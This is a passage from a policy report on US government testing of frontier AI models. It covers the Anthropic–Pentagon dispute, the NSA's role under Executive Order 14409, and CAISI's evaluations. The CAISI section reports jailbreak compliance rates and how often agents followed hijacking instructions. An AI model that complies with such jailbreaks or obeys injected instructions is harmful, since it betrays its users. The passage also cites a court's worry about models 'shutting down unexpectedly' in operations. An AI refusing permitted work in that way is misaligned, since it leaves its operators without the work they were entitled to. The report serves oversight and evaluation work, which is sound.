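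Trump announced the order on 27 February, about an hour before Hegseth's deadline. Agencies had to "immediately cease" working with Anthropic's technology, though he gave them six months to phase it out. Hegseth then called the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually applies to foreign adversaries. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

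OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. Salem reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement included "human responsibility for the use of force" and prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance. These terms sound very close to what Anthropic had asked for, but OpenAI's contract also allowed "all lawful purposes", according to mitú's *The United States government is mad that Anthropic won’t let them use*, and Altman said the department already reflected the two principles in law and policy. OpenAI could accept the government's rules as the limit, while Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even if those rules changed. "Human responsibility" is also a looser standard than human involvement, since a commander can be responsible for a weapon that picks its own targets.

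OpenAI kept some practical control. It said it had full discretion over its "safety stack", the technical safeguards around its models, and that its staff with security clearances would be involved. How much protection this offers depends on what happens when OpenAI's safeguards block a use the Pentagon considers lawful.

### Should a supplier set terms for the military?

The government's main argument is that decisions about what the armed forces may do belong to Congress, the courts and elected officials, not to Anthropic's unelected managers. Trump accused the company of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". On this view, if every supplier added its own rules of war, commanders would have to follow many different private policies that voters could not change.

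The government also argued that the limits could make Claude unreliable in an emergency. Salem, citing the Washington Post, wrote that the dispute came to a head over whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a missile heading for the United States in a hypothetical nuclear attack. Officers would have only minutes to act, with no time to check the contract. An appeals court later found the worry about reliability reasonable. According to Reuters, its majority opinion described the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

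These are good reasons to buy from someone else, but much weaker reasons to stop a company that makes aircraft parts from using Claude in its accounts department. The reliability argument also supports Anthropic's position, because an autonomous weapon that misidentifies its targets can wreck an operation too. And Anthropic had stated its limits openly, so the Pentagon could plan around them.

The quarrel may not have been only about the contract. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" and of trying to get regulation written in its own favour, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Some officials already disliked Anthropic for its warnings about AI and might eventually have moved against it even without a contract dispute. That makes it harder to tell from this case whether purchasing disputes affect safety testing.

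### CAISI's access

There is fairly good evidence that CAISI kept testing Anthropic's models. On 7 April, less than six weeks after the order, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. It gave access only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Two weeks later Axios wrote that CAISI had reportedly been testing Mythos, and an Anthropic official told Axios that the company had briefed the Commerce Department on what the model could do. In the spring Commerce described its testing agreement with Anthropic as ongoing, and in June CAISI appears to have tested the next Mythos model.

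It is less clear how this testing fitted with Trump's order to stop immediately. The six-month phase-out may have covered it, or officials may not have counted testing a model as using it. A court may also have suspended the order, since The Slop News, a minor website, reported that a federal judge temporarily blocked it in the spring. If the block held, the order had full legal force for weeks rather than six months.

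Some officials also wanted the model badly enough to look past the dispute. The NSA was using Mythos in April even though its parent department had designated Anthropic a risk, but parts of the agency had lost access to Mythos 5 by late June (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called Mythos a "separate national security moment" while the designation was still in effect, according to Futurism's *Myth or Mythos*. CAISI's access is therefore weak evidence that the government protects safety testing from its disputes with companies, since a less impressive model might not have received the same treatment.

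Anthropic could also have ended the testing, because its agreement with CAISI was voluntary. The company was suing the government, and it later told a court that the designation had cost it billions of dollars. But there is no sign that it withheld a model from CAISI in response.

CAISI became harder to see in Anthropic's publications. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from early February, had entries on CAISI's tests. Anthropic thanked external testers "including government organizations" in the introduction to the Mythos Preview card, but didn't name them. The June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has sections on UK AISI's tests of cyber capability, safeguards and alignment, but none devoted to an American government tester. Press reports indicate that CAISI kept testing, though anyone who relied on the headings could easily conclude that it had stopped. Anthropic may have made the change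 for reasons unrelated to the dispute.

If the press accounts are right, the quarrel also affected CAISI, because Collin Burns lost the director's job over it. The centre kept its access to Anthropic's models but lost a director with inside knowledge of how the company built and tested them.

### The nuclear tests

In early March, Salem reported the Energy Department's statement about its review in the Exchange Monitor, a trade publication that covers the nuclear weapons complex. The article said the feud might affect the NNSA's work with Anthropic. The agency's spokesperson said the department was acting "as directed by President Trump", but did not say that any test had stopped. Neither the department nor Anthropic appears to have announced the outcome of the review, so the tests could have ended, paused for the review or continued throughout.

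Anthropic's system cards no longer had a nuclear section after the order, but that doesn't settle whether the break affected testing. The Mythos Preview card was the first that Anthropic wrote under its February safety policy, which had dropped nuclear risk, so the section would probably have disappeared even without the dispute between Amodei and Hegseth.

The same card contains a small hint that the NNSA's work continued after the order. Anthropic gave the model to external groups for testing in several areas, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. The NNSA may have been one of the government organisations among them. But Anthropic didn't say which organisation tested what, and the CBRN reference could equally be to testing by UK AISI, which also covers chemical and biological risks.

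Testing might have continued in a limited form. The NNSA ran its early tests on a top secret system with Claude already installed, so its staff could perhaps have kept questioning that old model without a new contract. To test a new one, they would have needed Anthropic's agreement and someone to install it. The programme might then have officially continued while falling behind the models people were using. This is only a possibility, since the NNSA hasn't described how it gets new models.

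Some laboratories may have cut back their use of Claude before anyone told them to. *Can your lab still use Claude?* (Buntz, 2026) reports that, days after the order, defence contractors and federally funded laboratories didn't know whether they could keep using Claude without risking their government work. Private contractors run the NNSA's weapons laboratories, which also do work for the Pentagon. A cautious manager there had little to gain from using Claude while lawyers worked out what Hegseth's declaration meant.

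### One order for buying and testing

Trump's order had no known exemption for safety work. The Energy Department put all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of its products under review, so it evidently thought the order could cover everything it did with the company. Government testers would then have to ask whether they could still check Anthropic's models, which people outside government were still using.

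Claude was in the same position. The order reduced the government's use of the model but not the public's, and the NNSA tests for what a member of the public might do with it. Ending the tests would have left the government less informed about the danger without reducing it. The missing exemption is therefore hard to defend, even for someone who fully accepts the Pentagon's side of the contract dispute. It may well have been an oversight, since Trump announced the order on social media at the end of a public row.

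No public evidence suggests that CAISI or the NNSA altered test results, either to make Claude look more dangerous and help the Pentagon's case or to make it look less dangerous and keep it available. But outsiders would struggle to detect an altered result because the NNSA's scores are secret. The publicly reported reasons for the designation were the unresolved contract terms and the chance that Claude's restrictions would make it fail in military use, not either body's findings.

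### A thaw and a second shutdown

*They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) reports that the White House had led an improvement in relations with Anthropic by June. Export controls imposed on about 12 June then led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers (DiMolfetta, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, 2026). A White House official told Axios that "our hands were tied". Axios's sources blamed the speed of the technology and personality clashes for the hasty use of "a blunt instrument".

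The administration lifted the restrictions about two and a half weeks later (ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026)). Trump no longer regarded Anthropic as a national security threat and said it had responded "very quickly" and "responsibly", according to iTnews' *Trump no longer views Anthropic as national security threat*.

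The June controls responded to fears of cyber attacks, so they aren't a second example of a purchasing dispute spreading to other agencies. But they show that the president's improved opinion had limited effect on the Pentagon, which kept the designation and continued removing Claude.

The Pentagon reportedly stopped using Anthropic's tools in early October, after two deadlines for removing them had passed. Trump's six-month period ended on 27 August, and the 180-day limit set by the Pentagon's chief information officer on 6 March ended on 2 September. An official had conceded to Axios in February that Claude would be difficult to replace quickly.

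### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company challenged him in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic, calling the designation before the court "illegal and baseless". Lin found that the government had wanted to make "a public example" of the company for criticising it (Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Lin also blocked Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors, but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude, according to Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*. The government planned to appeal (Stanciuc (2026), in *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*).

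On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on the other designation, which rested on a 2018 law about the security of government supply chains. The majority found enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable for military operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a company that openly enforces limits on its product is not the kind of supply-chain risk the law covers (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)).

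The two rulings have very different consequences for testers.

| Measure | Testing it could affect | Position after the rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to all agencies | The NNSA's and CAISI's tests | Lin blocked it |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic | Work at laboratories run by military contractors | Lin blocked it |
| Designation challenged in San Francisco | Tests by the Pentagon and its contractors | Lin struck it down |
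| Designation under the 2018 law | Tests on Pentagon systems, including the NSA's | The appeals court upheld it |

The Energy and Commerce departments aren't part of the Department of War, so the surviving designation doesn't directly stop them from testing Claude. But it could complicate joint work. CAISI's taskforce includes the NSA and the Pentagon's AI office, and their staff might be unable to run an Anthropic model on their own systems even when civilian colleagues can.

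Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gave the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

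A win for Anthropic would remove the remaining designation, but it wouldn't oblige the Pentagon to buy from the company or the NNSA to test Claude. The NNSA and Anthropic started the testing programme by agreement, and either could let it lapse without telling the public.

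## Can the NSA judge models that it also uses?

On 2 June 2026 President Trump put the NSA's director in charge of deciding which AI models are so good at hacking that they need special handling. By then the NSA had been using one such model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, for at least six weeks. The agency knows more about computer attacks than any other part of the US government, which is a good reason to involve it. But under Trump's order the agency also helps write the standard, applies it in secret and may get early access to the models that meet it. No published rule stops the NSA from using that access to break into foreign networks.

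### What Trump ordered

Executive Order 14409 followed weeks of argument about who should test models. In May the Washington Post reported that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over the job, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). Kevin Hassett, one of Trump's economic advisers, suggested that models should have to be proven safe before release, like new drugs. Other officials backed away from the idea within a day. One wanted "partnership" with companies instead, according to Simple News Channel's *White House distances itself from tighter AI regulation* (2026), a repost of a Politico story.

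The rules for frontier models are in section 3 of the order, which Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out in full. Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cyber agency CISA 60 days to produce two things:

- a classified benchmarking process for models' "advanced cyber capabilities", with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model"
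- a voluntary framework through which developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and choose those partners together with the government

Trump added that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

The Commerce Department, which had led the government's testing of frontier models, was given a small role. The three agencies had to consult it, through NIST, when designing the benchmark and the framework. When making a determination, the NSA's director is to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others in the Department of War, but isn't required to consult Commerce.

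It isn't entirely clear what the director determines. The sentence about the threshold comes right before the words "such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA", so the director might set the threshold, decide which models pass it, or both. Most commentators think the director decides which models are covered. If the director also makes the final decision on the threshold, the Treasury and CISA have much less influence than they seem to.

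The order deals only with hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens would not be covered. Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* collects responses from researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. One of the researchers, Theo Bearman, wanted the designation to take account of chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities too.

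### One model's path through the process

Suppose an invented company builds a model called Larch and cooperates at every stage.

1. Before Larch exists, the NSA, the Treasury and CISA write a set of hacking tasks and decide that a model scoring 70 out of 100 is covered. The NSA is a rule-maker.
2. The company asks whether Larch is covered. Larch scores 74, and the NSA's director designates it. The NSA is the judge. The company may never learn the score or the threshold, because the agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate".
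3. The company gives the government access to Larch for 30 days. The NSA is a possible user, since Trump didn't specify which agencies get access or restrict them to testing.
4. The company and the government choose a bank, a power company and a defence contractor to receive Larch next. The NSA may be a judge again if it helps decide whom to trust, and its department may benefit from what the contractor does with the model.
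5. The company releases Larch to the public. The NSA has no formal role, because the order gives it no power to forbid a release.

The government's head start over the public can be longer than 30 days, because the 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model. If Larch goes to the government on 1 March, to the partners on 31 March and to the public on 30 April, the government gets it 60 days before the public. But 30 days is a maximum, so a reluctant company could give the government the model only two days before the partners.

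The company can't avoid the designation by declining to hand over Larch, because the NSA can test the model like any other customer once it is on sale. In Breaking Defense (2026), Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that the agency makes the decision "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest".

The threshold also affects how many unreleased models the government sees, since companies that choose to take part have to offer early access only to covered models. An agency that wanted to try out as many new models as possible would have a reason to set the threshold low. But a low threshold would also be the cautious choice for an agency worried about hackers, so it wouldn't reveal the agency's motive.

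### What the NSA does with frontier models

The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). Kosiba didn't name the models the agency used or say whether any developer had given it an unreleased one. "Access" could mean using a model on a company's servers, installing a copy inside a government system, or borrowing one to test classified networks.

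Some of the planned uses are for intelligence work. The NSA collects huge amounts of data, including intercepted foreign communications and signals from radar and weapons. David Imbordino, who heads its cybersecurity directorate, said in September that the agency was considering using AI to sort through far more of this material, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026). His directorate both collects intelligence and defends networks.

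Accounts of how the NSA uses Mythos come mostly from unnamed sources, such as the two who told Axios in April that the agency was using the model. In June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations and that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the agency to adapt the model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* relayed that Mythos could be used to break into networks in China or Iran. It was unclear whether the engineers took part in active operations.

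The New York Times gave a milder account in August. According to Defense One, the Times reported that the NSA was using versions of Mythos experimentally, to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because finding a weakness in a foreign network is usually a step towards breaking into it. Neither account establishes that the NSA has used Mythos to help break into a network.

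The NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, designates models and also commands US Cyber Command, the military's force for cyber operations, including attacks. Before becoming director, Rudd called these and two related roles "equally important and interconnected" in written answers published by the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026). Even if the NSA split its testers from its spies, both groups would still answer to the same general, who could have reasons both to restrict a model and to keep it available.

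### Could early access serve offensive work?

The order makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cyber security, insider risks, intellectual property, nondisclosure and "use". Trump didn't define "use", which could support a strict rule, such as a promise to run Larch only for testing. But the other items in the list mostly protect the developer's secrets, so a requirement about "use" might only stop an agency from copying the company's technology.

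The rest of the order doesn't limit early access to defensive uses. Its stated purposes include hardening networks and deploying the best technology "to confront any and all threats to our country". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reads the order as directing agencies to assess how models might help with both defensive and offensive cyber operations. Three days after the order, Trump signed the memorandum telling national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. That instruction is in tension with a promise to keep a new model out of use after testing it.

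In the Politico story from May, an unnamed official said that part of the goal of early access was to let the intelligence agencies "study and exploit the tools" before Russia and China knew about the new capabilities. This suggests that at least one official hoped for offensive benefits, though "exploit" may just have meant "make use of", and this was one person's account of a plan that was still changing. Bearman, by contrast, expected the government to use models for defence during the 30 days.

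A rule that separated testing from attacking would be hard to write anyway. To find out whether Larch can break into networks, testers have to let it try. Using a practice network full of invented companies is clearly a test, but using a careful copy of an Iranian ministry's network may also be a rehearsal for an attack. The 30-day limit wouldn't help much either, because when the company takes Larch back, the testers still know about every software flaw it found.

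A developer could ask for stronger terms in its own agreement with the government, such as requirements that agencies use the model only for evaluation and defence and report any flaws to the makers of the software. The law firm Ropes & Gray noted that the details were still open to negotiation and advised developers to scrutinise them before taking part. A company without such terms could not rely on the order, which creates no rights enforceable in court. After the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, however, a company might hesitate to ask for limits on military use.

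So the order itself would not prevent the use of early access for offensive work. The framework the agencies later wrote might, but the White House hasn't published it.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework on time, by 1 August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that a White House official confirmed it was complete but would not describe its contents. The next day, officials went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. Only participating companies would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Allied governments didn't know whether they could be trusted partners.

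Trump had required the benchmark to be classified, but not the framework. Hacking tests lose much of their value if developers can train on them, and a detailed test might reveal how the NSA itself attacks networks. A rule about what agencies may do with a borrowed model seems much less likely to help an enemy. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the framework's secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) also reported a worry that Washington might be quietly deciding which companies got a head start.

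A Semafor columnist was less concerned, and thought the government had little to hide because it hadn't yet worked out how to test these models. That was plausible in August, when it was unclear from Kosiba's remarks whether any company had submitted a model through the programme.

The one rule that became known is that the programme would leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download. The White House told developers this in August. On the same day, the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said the administration wanted the whole world to prefer American open-source AI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The NSA can still download and test an open model after its release, but by then it is too late to keep the model from hackers. The programme therefore leaves out the releases that would be hardest to undo.

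CBS News found that the White House still hadn't released the framework on 10 September, and it appears to have stayed unpublished since. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported a lawsuit against federal agencies in early September, amid allegations that the administration could be using the framework to hide corruption.

By December the NSA's role seemed larger than the order suggests. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the agency examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slowed them down. The administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei didn't name the models or explain how officials had stopped them.

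Trump ruled out reading section 3 as a source of power to license models, which seems to include rejecting them, but he left the government's other powers in place. Less than two weeks after the order, the administration used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market. Companies that know this may treat a request from the NSA almost as an instruction.

The NSA disputed part of the story two days later. It told Lotz (2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*) that it was "not slowing down advances in technology" and was working with the AI companies to protect them from foreign spies. This general denial could be true even if the NSA had delayed a particular model. The framework and the designations are both secret, so outsiders can't tell which account is closer to the truth.

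### Is anyone else qualified?

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. Its author, Mingyan Liu, mainly worries about mistakes, because nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the access to catch them. Liu wants outside research centres to assess the evaluation standards. A badly designed benchmark could miss a dangerous model even if everyone at the NSA was honest and had no interest in using the model.

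The best argument for the arrangement is the NSA's expertise. VandeHei called it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team the top models. CAISI was far smaller. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office noted that officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its findings, so it had little chance to show outsiders what it could do.

The NSA can also run tests that a civilian body could hardly attempt. Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, told a hearing in June that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. According to SecurityWeek, an official later corrected this, saying that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours but that this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time. Even the corrected version is alarming, and it came from testing on classified systems, which few outsiders can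 access.

The NSA is probably not the only agency with the expertise to test models' cyber capabilities. CAISI tested them before the order, and UK AISI, whose testers work for a civilian department, has done so for years. The NSA's expertise is a better reason to have it write and run the tests than to give its director the final decision. Trump could have left the designation to the director of CISA, which defends civilian networks and doesn't spy on foreign ones, with the NSA as adviser.

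### The weakened random number generator

The NSA's double role has caused trouble before. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods for generating random numbers, which computers need to make encryption keys. Anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys and read messages encrypted with them. The NSA had promoted one of the four methods, Dual_EC_DRBG, although it was far slower than the others.

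The method uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q, and a secret number, s. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working backwards to find the number is practically impossible. In each round, the generator calculates sQ and outputs most of the digits of its first coordinate. It then calculates sP, whose first coordinate becomes the next secret number.

This is secure only if nobody knows how P and Q are related. Suppose whoever chose the points picked a number d and made P equal to dQ. An eavesdropper who knows d can take the output, recover the point sQ and multiply it by d:

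d × sQ = s × dQ = sP

This gives the eavesdropper the next secret number, which reveals all the later output. The generator leaves out 16 bits in each round, but that leaves only 65,536 possibilities to try.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two cryptographers at Microsoft, pointed this out in 2007 without accusing anyone of knowing d. The standard stayed in force for six more years, until press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicated that the NSA had planted the weakness. NIST then advised people to stop using the method and later removed it from the standard. Nobody has published d, so the case against the NSA rests on the documents and the points' unexplained origin. The NSA's former research director later called the agency's continued support for the method after 2007 "regrettable".

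Others could exploit the weakness too. In 2015 Juniper Networks, which makes network equipment, found that an intruder had altered some of its software. The software used Dual_EC_DRBG with a different Q, and the intruder had replaced that Q with one that would have let someone decrypt customers' traffic.

After the scandal, an outside panel told NIST in 2014 to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. In 2016 NIST adopted a more open process for writing its encryption standards, with public comment and clearer rules on the NSA's involvement. It then ran an open competition for encryption that could withstand quantum computers. In 2022 two researchers in Belgium broke a version of SIKE, one of the remaining candidates, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. Because the design was public, they could find the flaw before NIST decided whether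 to make SIKE a standard.

The NSA advised the civilian agency that published the Dual_EC_DRBG standard. Executive Order 14409 reverses those roles, so the NSA's director makes the determination with advice from the civilian agency. The benchmark is also classified, so outside researchers can't examine it as Shumow and Ferguson examined the generator.

The comparison has limits. Encryption can be secure even when everyone knows the method, as long as the key is secret, but a hacking test gets worse when developers can see the questions. The NSA gained from a weak encryption standard because other people would rely on it. It has less obvious reason to want a weak test of hacking ability, since its own department's networks are among the targets. It is more likely to leave its favourite attack methods out of the benchmark to avoid revealing them to developers. A model that was very good at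 those methods could then score below the threshold.

### Keeping or disclosing software flaws

When the US government finds a flaw in software that millions of people use, it also has to decide whether to tell the software's maker, who will fix it, or keep the flaw secret and use it to spy. The government makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which "equities" means the competing interests of different agencies.

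Under a charter that the White House published in 2017, an agency that finds a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a board from ten departments and agencies. The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, and the CIA have seats, but so do Commerce, the Treasury, the State Department and Homeland Security. Members vote if they can't agree, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. The charter favours disclosure in most cases, and the board must review each year the flaws it keeps secret. The NSA runs the board's secretariat, but it can't settle a disputed case alone.

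The NSA's record on disclosing software flaws is mixed. It reportedly kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for more than five years, along with EternalBlue, a tool for exploiting it. Someone then stole the tool, and Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, reportedly after the NSA warned the company. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to spread to computers that hadn't installed the fix, including many in British hospitals. In January 2020, however, the NSA told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checks whether software is genuine, and publicly took credit for finding it.

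The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. That figure offers limited reassurance because it doesn't show how serious the other 9% were, and a single serious flaw, such as the one EternalBlue exploited, can do more harm than many minor ones.

There is no equivalent board for models like Larch. Although a single flaw can go to ten departments and agencies for a decision, one official decides about a model that might find thousands of flaws. That official has to consult some colleagues but doesn't need anyone's agreement.

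The order also doesn't specify what happens to flaws that a model finds during early access. It sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to find flaws and coordinate fixes, which suggests the administration wants most of them repaired. But it doesn't require the NSA to send its discoveries there, and it doesn't mention the equities process. The charter allows agreements with private companies that limit what the government can disclose. A nondisclosure agreement meant to protect Larch could therefore keep a flaw in someone else's software secret.

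The number of flaws may be a bigger problem. The government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in 2023, and the board that runs it was designed to meet about once a month. If Larch found 500 serious flaws in its first week, officials could not discuss each one properly. They would need a general rule, such as disclosing everything unless someone objects within days, and the choice of rule would matter more than any single vote.

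In the summer of 2026, according to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The NSA breaks codes and also protects the government's own, so it had reasons both to keep this quiet and to warn people. The administration asked the companies to pause the work. In early December, sooner than the companies had expected, the NSA publicly urged organisations to upgrade their encryption. OpenAI and Anthropic then announced that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, though they saw no immediate threat.

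The warning counts in the NSA's favour, since an agency that cared only about breaking codes would have preferred to stay silent. But the warning came after months of secrecy, and nobody outside government knows whether the agency used the findings in the meantime. The NSA also had less choice than it did with Dual_EC_DRBG, because this time several companies already knew about the weakness and could have announced it themselves.

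## How much do the public and researchers learn from government tests?

Outsiders learn a fair amount about how well models can hack, a little about chemistry and biology, and almost nothing about nuclear or conventional weapons. CAISI's reports are about Chinese models, so government findings on American models are mostly published by UK AISI or by the companies that built the models.

The table shows what each body had made public by early December 2026.

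| Field | CAISI / CAISSI | UK AISI | NNSA and NSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Reports on Chinese models, with American models' scores for comparison | Reports on named American and Chinese models | No test results |
| Chemical | A benchmark, through Scale AI | Trends across many models | No test results |
| Biological | How often models answer sensitive questions, but not whether the answers are right | Trends across many models | No test results |
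| Nuclear and radiological | None known | None known | Scores for a filter built with Anthropic, but none for Claude |
| Conventional military | None known | None known | None known |

### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. Under that name it had published three reports on a total of five models, all Chinese. Even counting the joint testing it published as the Safety Institute, fewer than one in five of its evaluations had become public. This comparison is rough because CAISI hasn't explained what it counts as one evaluation. Three rounds of tests on the same unreleased model might count as three.

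For the first report, in September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than the American ones to follow malicious instructions meant to hijack them. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

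Commerce Secretary Lutnick summarized CAISI's results as "American AI dominates". CAISI published the figures, so readers can check this claim, and the figures mostly support it on the tests CAISI chose. Readers have less information for judging the choice of tests. CAISI built some of its private benchmarks with other federal agencies, but NIST didn't name the agencies in its announcement, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon or the NSA helped.

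The next report was on Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI found it to be the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, best shows what outsiders gain from seeing the method. DeepSeek's own figures suggested that the model was about two months behind the American frontier. CAISI put the gap at about eight months, using nine benchmarks in five fields, including two that developers could not have trained on. CAISI chose the benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

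To combine the benchmarks into one number, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results. It then converts ability to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving.

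The combined number gives mathematics as much weight as hacking, so a model could score higher without getting any better at cyber attacks. This makes the number a poor guide to danger. But CAISI also published separate results. On a set of capture-the-flag puzzles, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%, though CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from a subset of the puzzles.

### American models as a yardstick

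CAISI doesn't appear to have published a comparable report on an American model. The closest release on NIST's list for the centre is a joint test with the British institute, from when both still had "Safety" in their names.

Two facts explain much of this. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, and CAISI's agreements with American developers provide for confidential sharing of results. A Chinese company that releases its model for anyone to download has no such agreement to keep the results confidential.

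American models do appear in the reports, as a yardstick for the Chinese ones. The most revealing case is a 21-page report on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. An appendix to NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives these cyber scores:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |

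ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser, and scores it on each stage of turning a flaw into a working attack. CTF-Archive is a set of capture-the-flag puzzles. CAISI tested the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off.

An American government score for Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had kept from the public, appeared in the appendix to a report on a different company's model. The score is useful, but a report on Mythos would contain much more. CAISI left Mythos out of the published tests of safeguards, and the report has no results on what any of the models could do to help someone make a weapon. The biology test measures whether a model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, "not accuracy". A model that gave a detailed but wrong answer would look worse on this test than one that gave a short, correct answer.

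Researchers can repeat some of this work because ExploitBench is public, GLM-5.2 is free to download, and CAISI listed the settings it used. CAISI also reproduced some of Z.ai's own results to check that it had set the model up correctly. But a university laboratory can't rerun the tests on Mythos Preview with the model's safeguards off, or check the scores on CAISI's private benchmarks.

Publication also lets outsiders notice discrepancies that they couldn't see if the benchmark were secret. CAISI and UK AISI tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, later in July. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Days earlier, CAISI had given GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on the same benchmark, with a margin of 0.9 points. The testers may have changed a setting, and the difference is too small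 to affect the conclusion.

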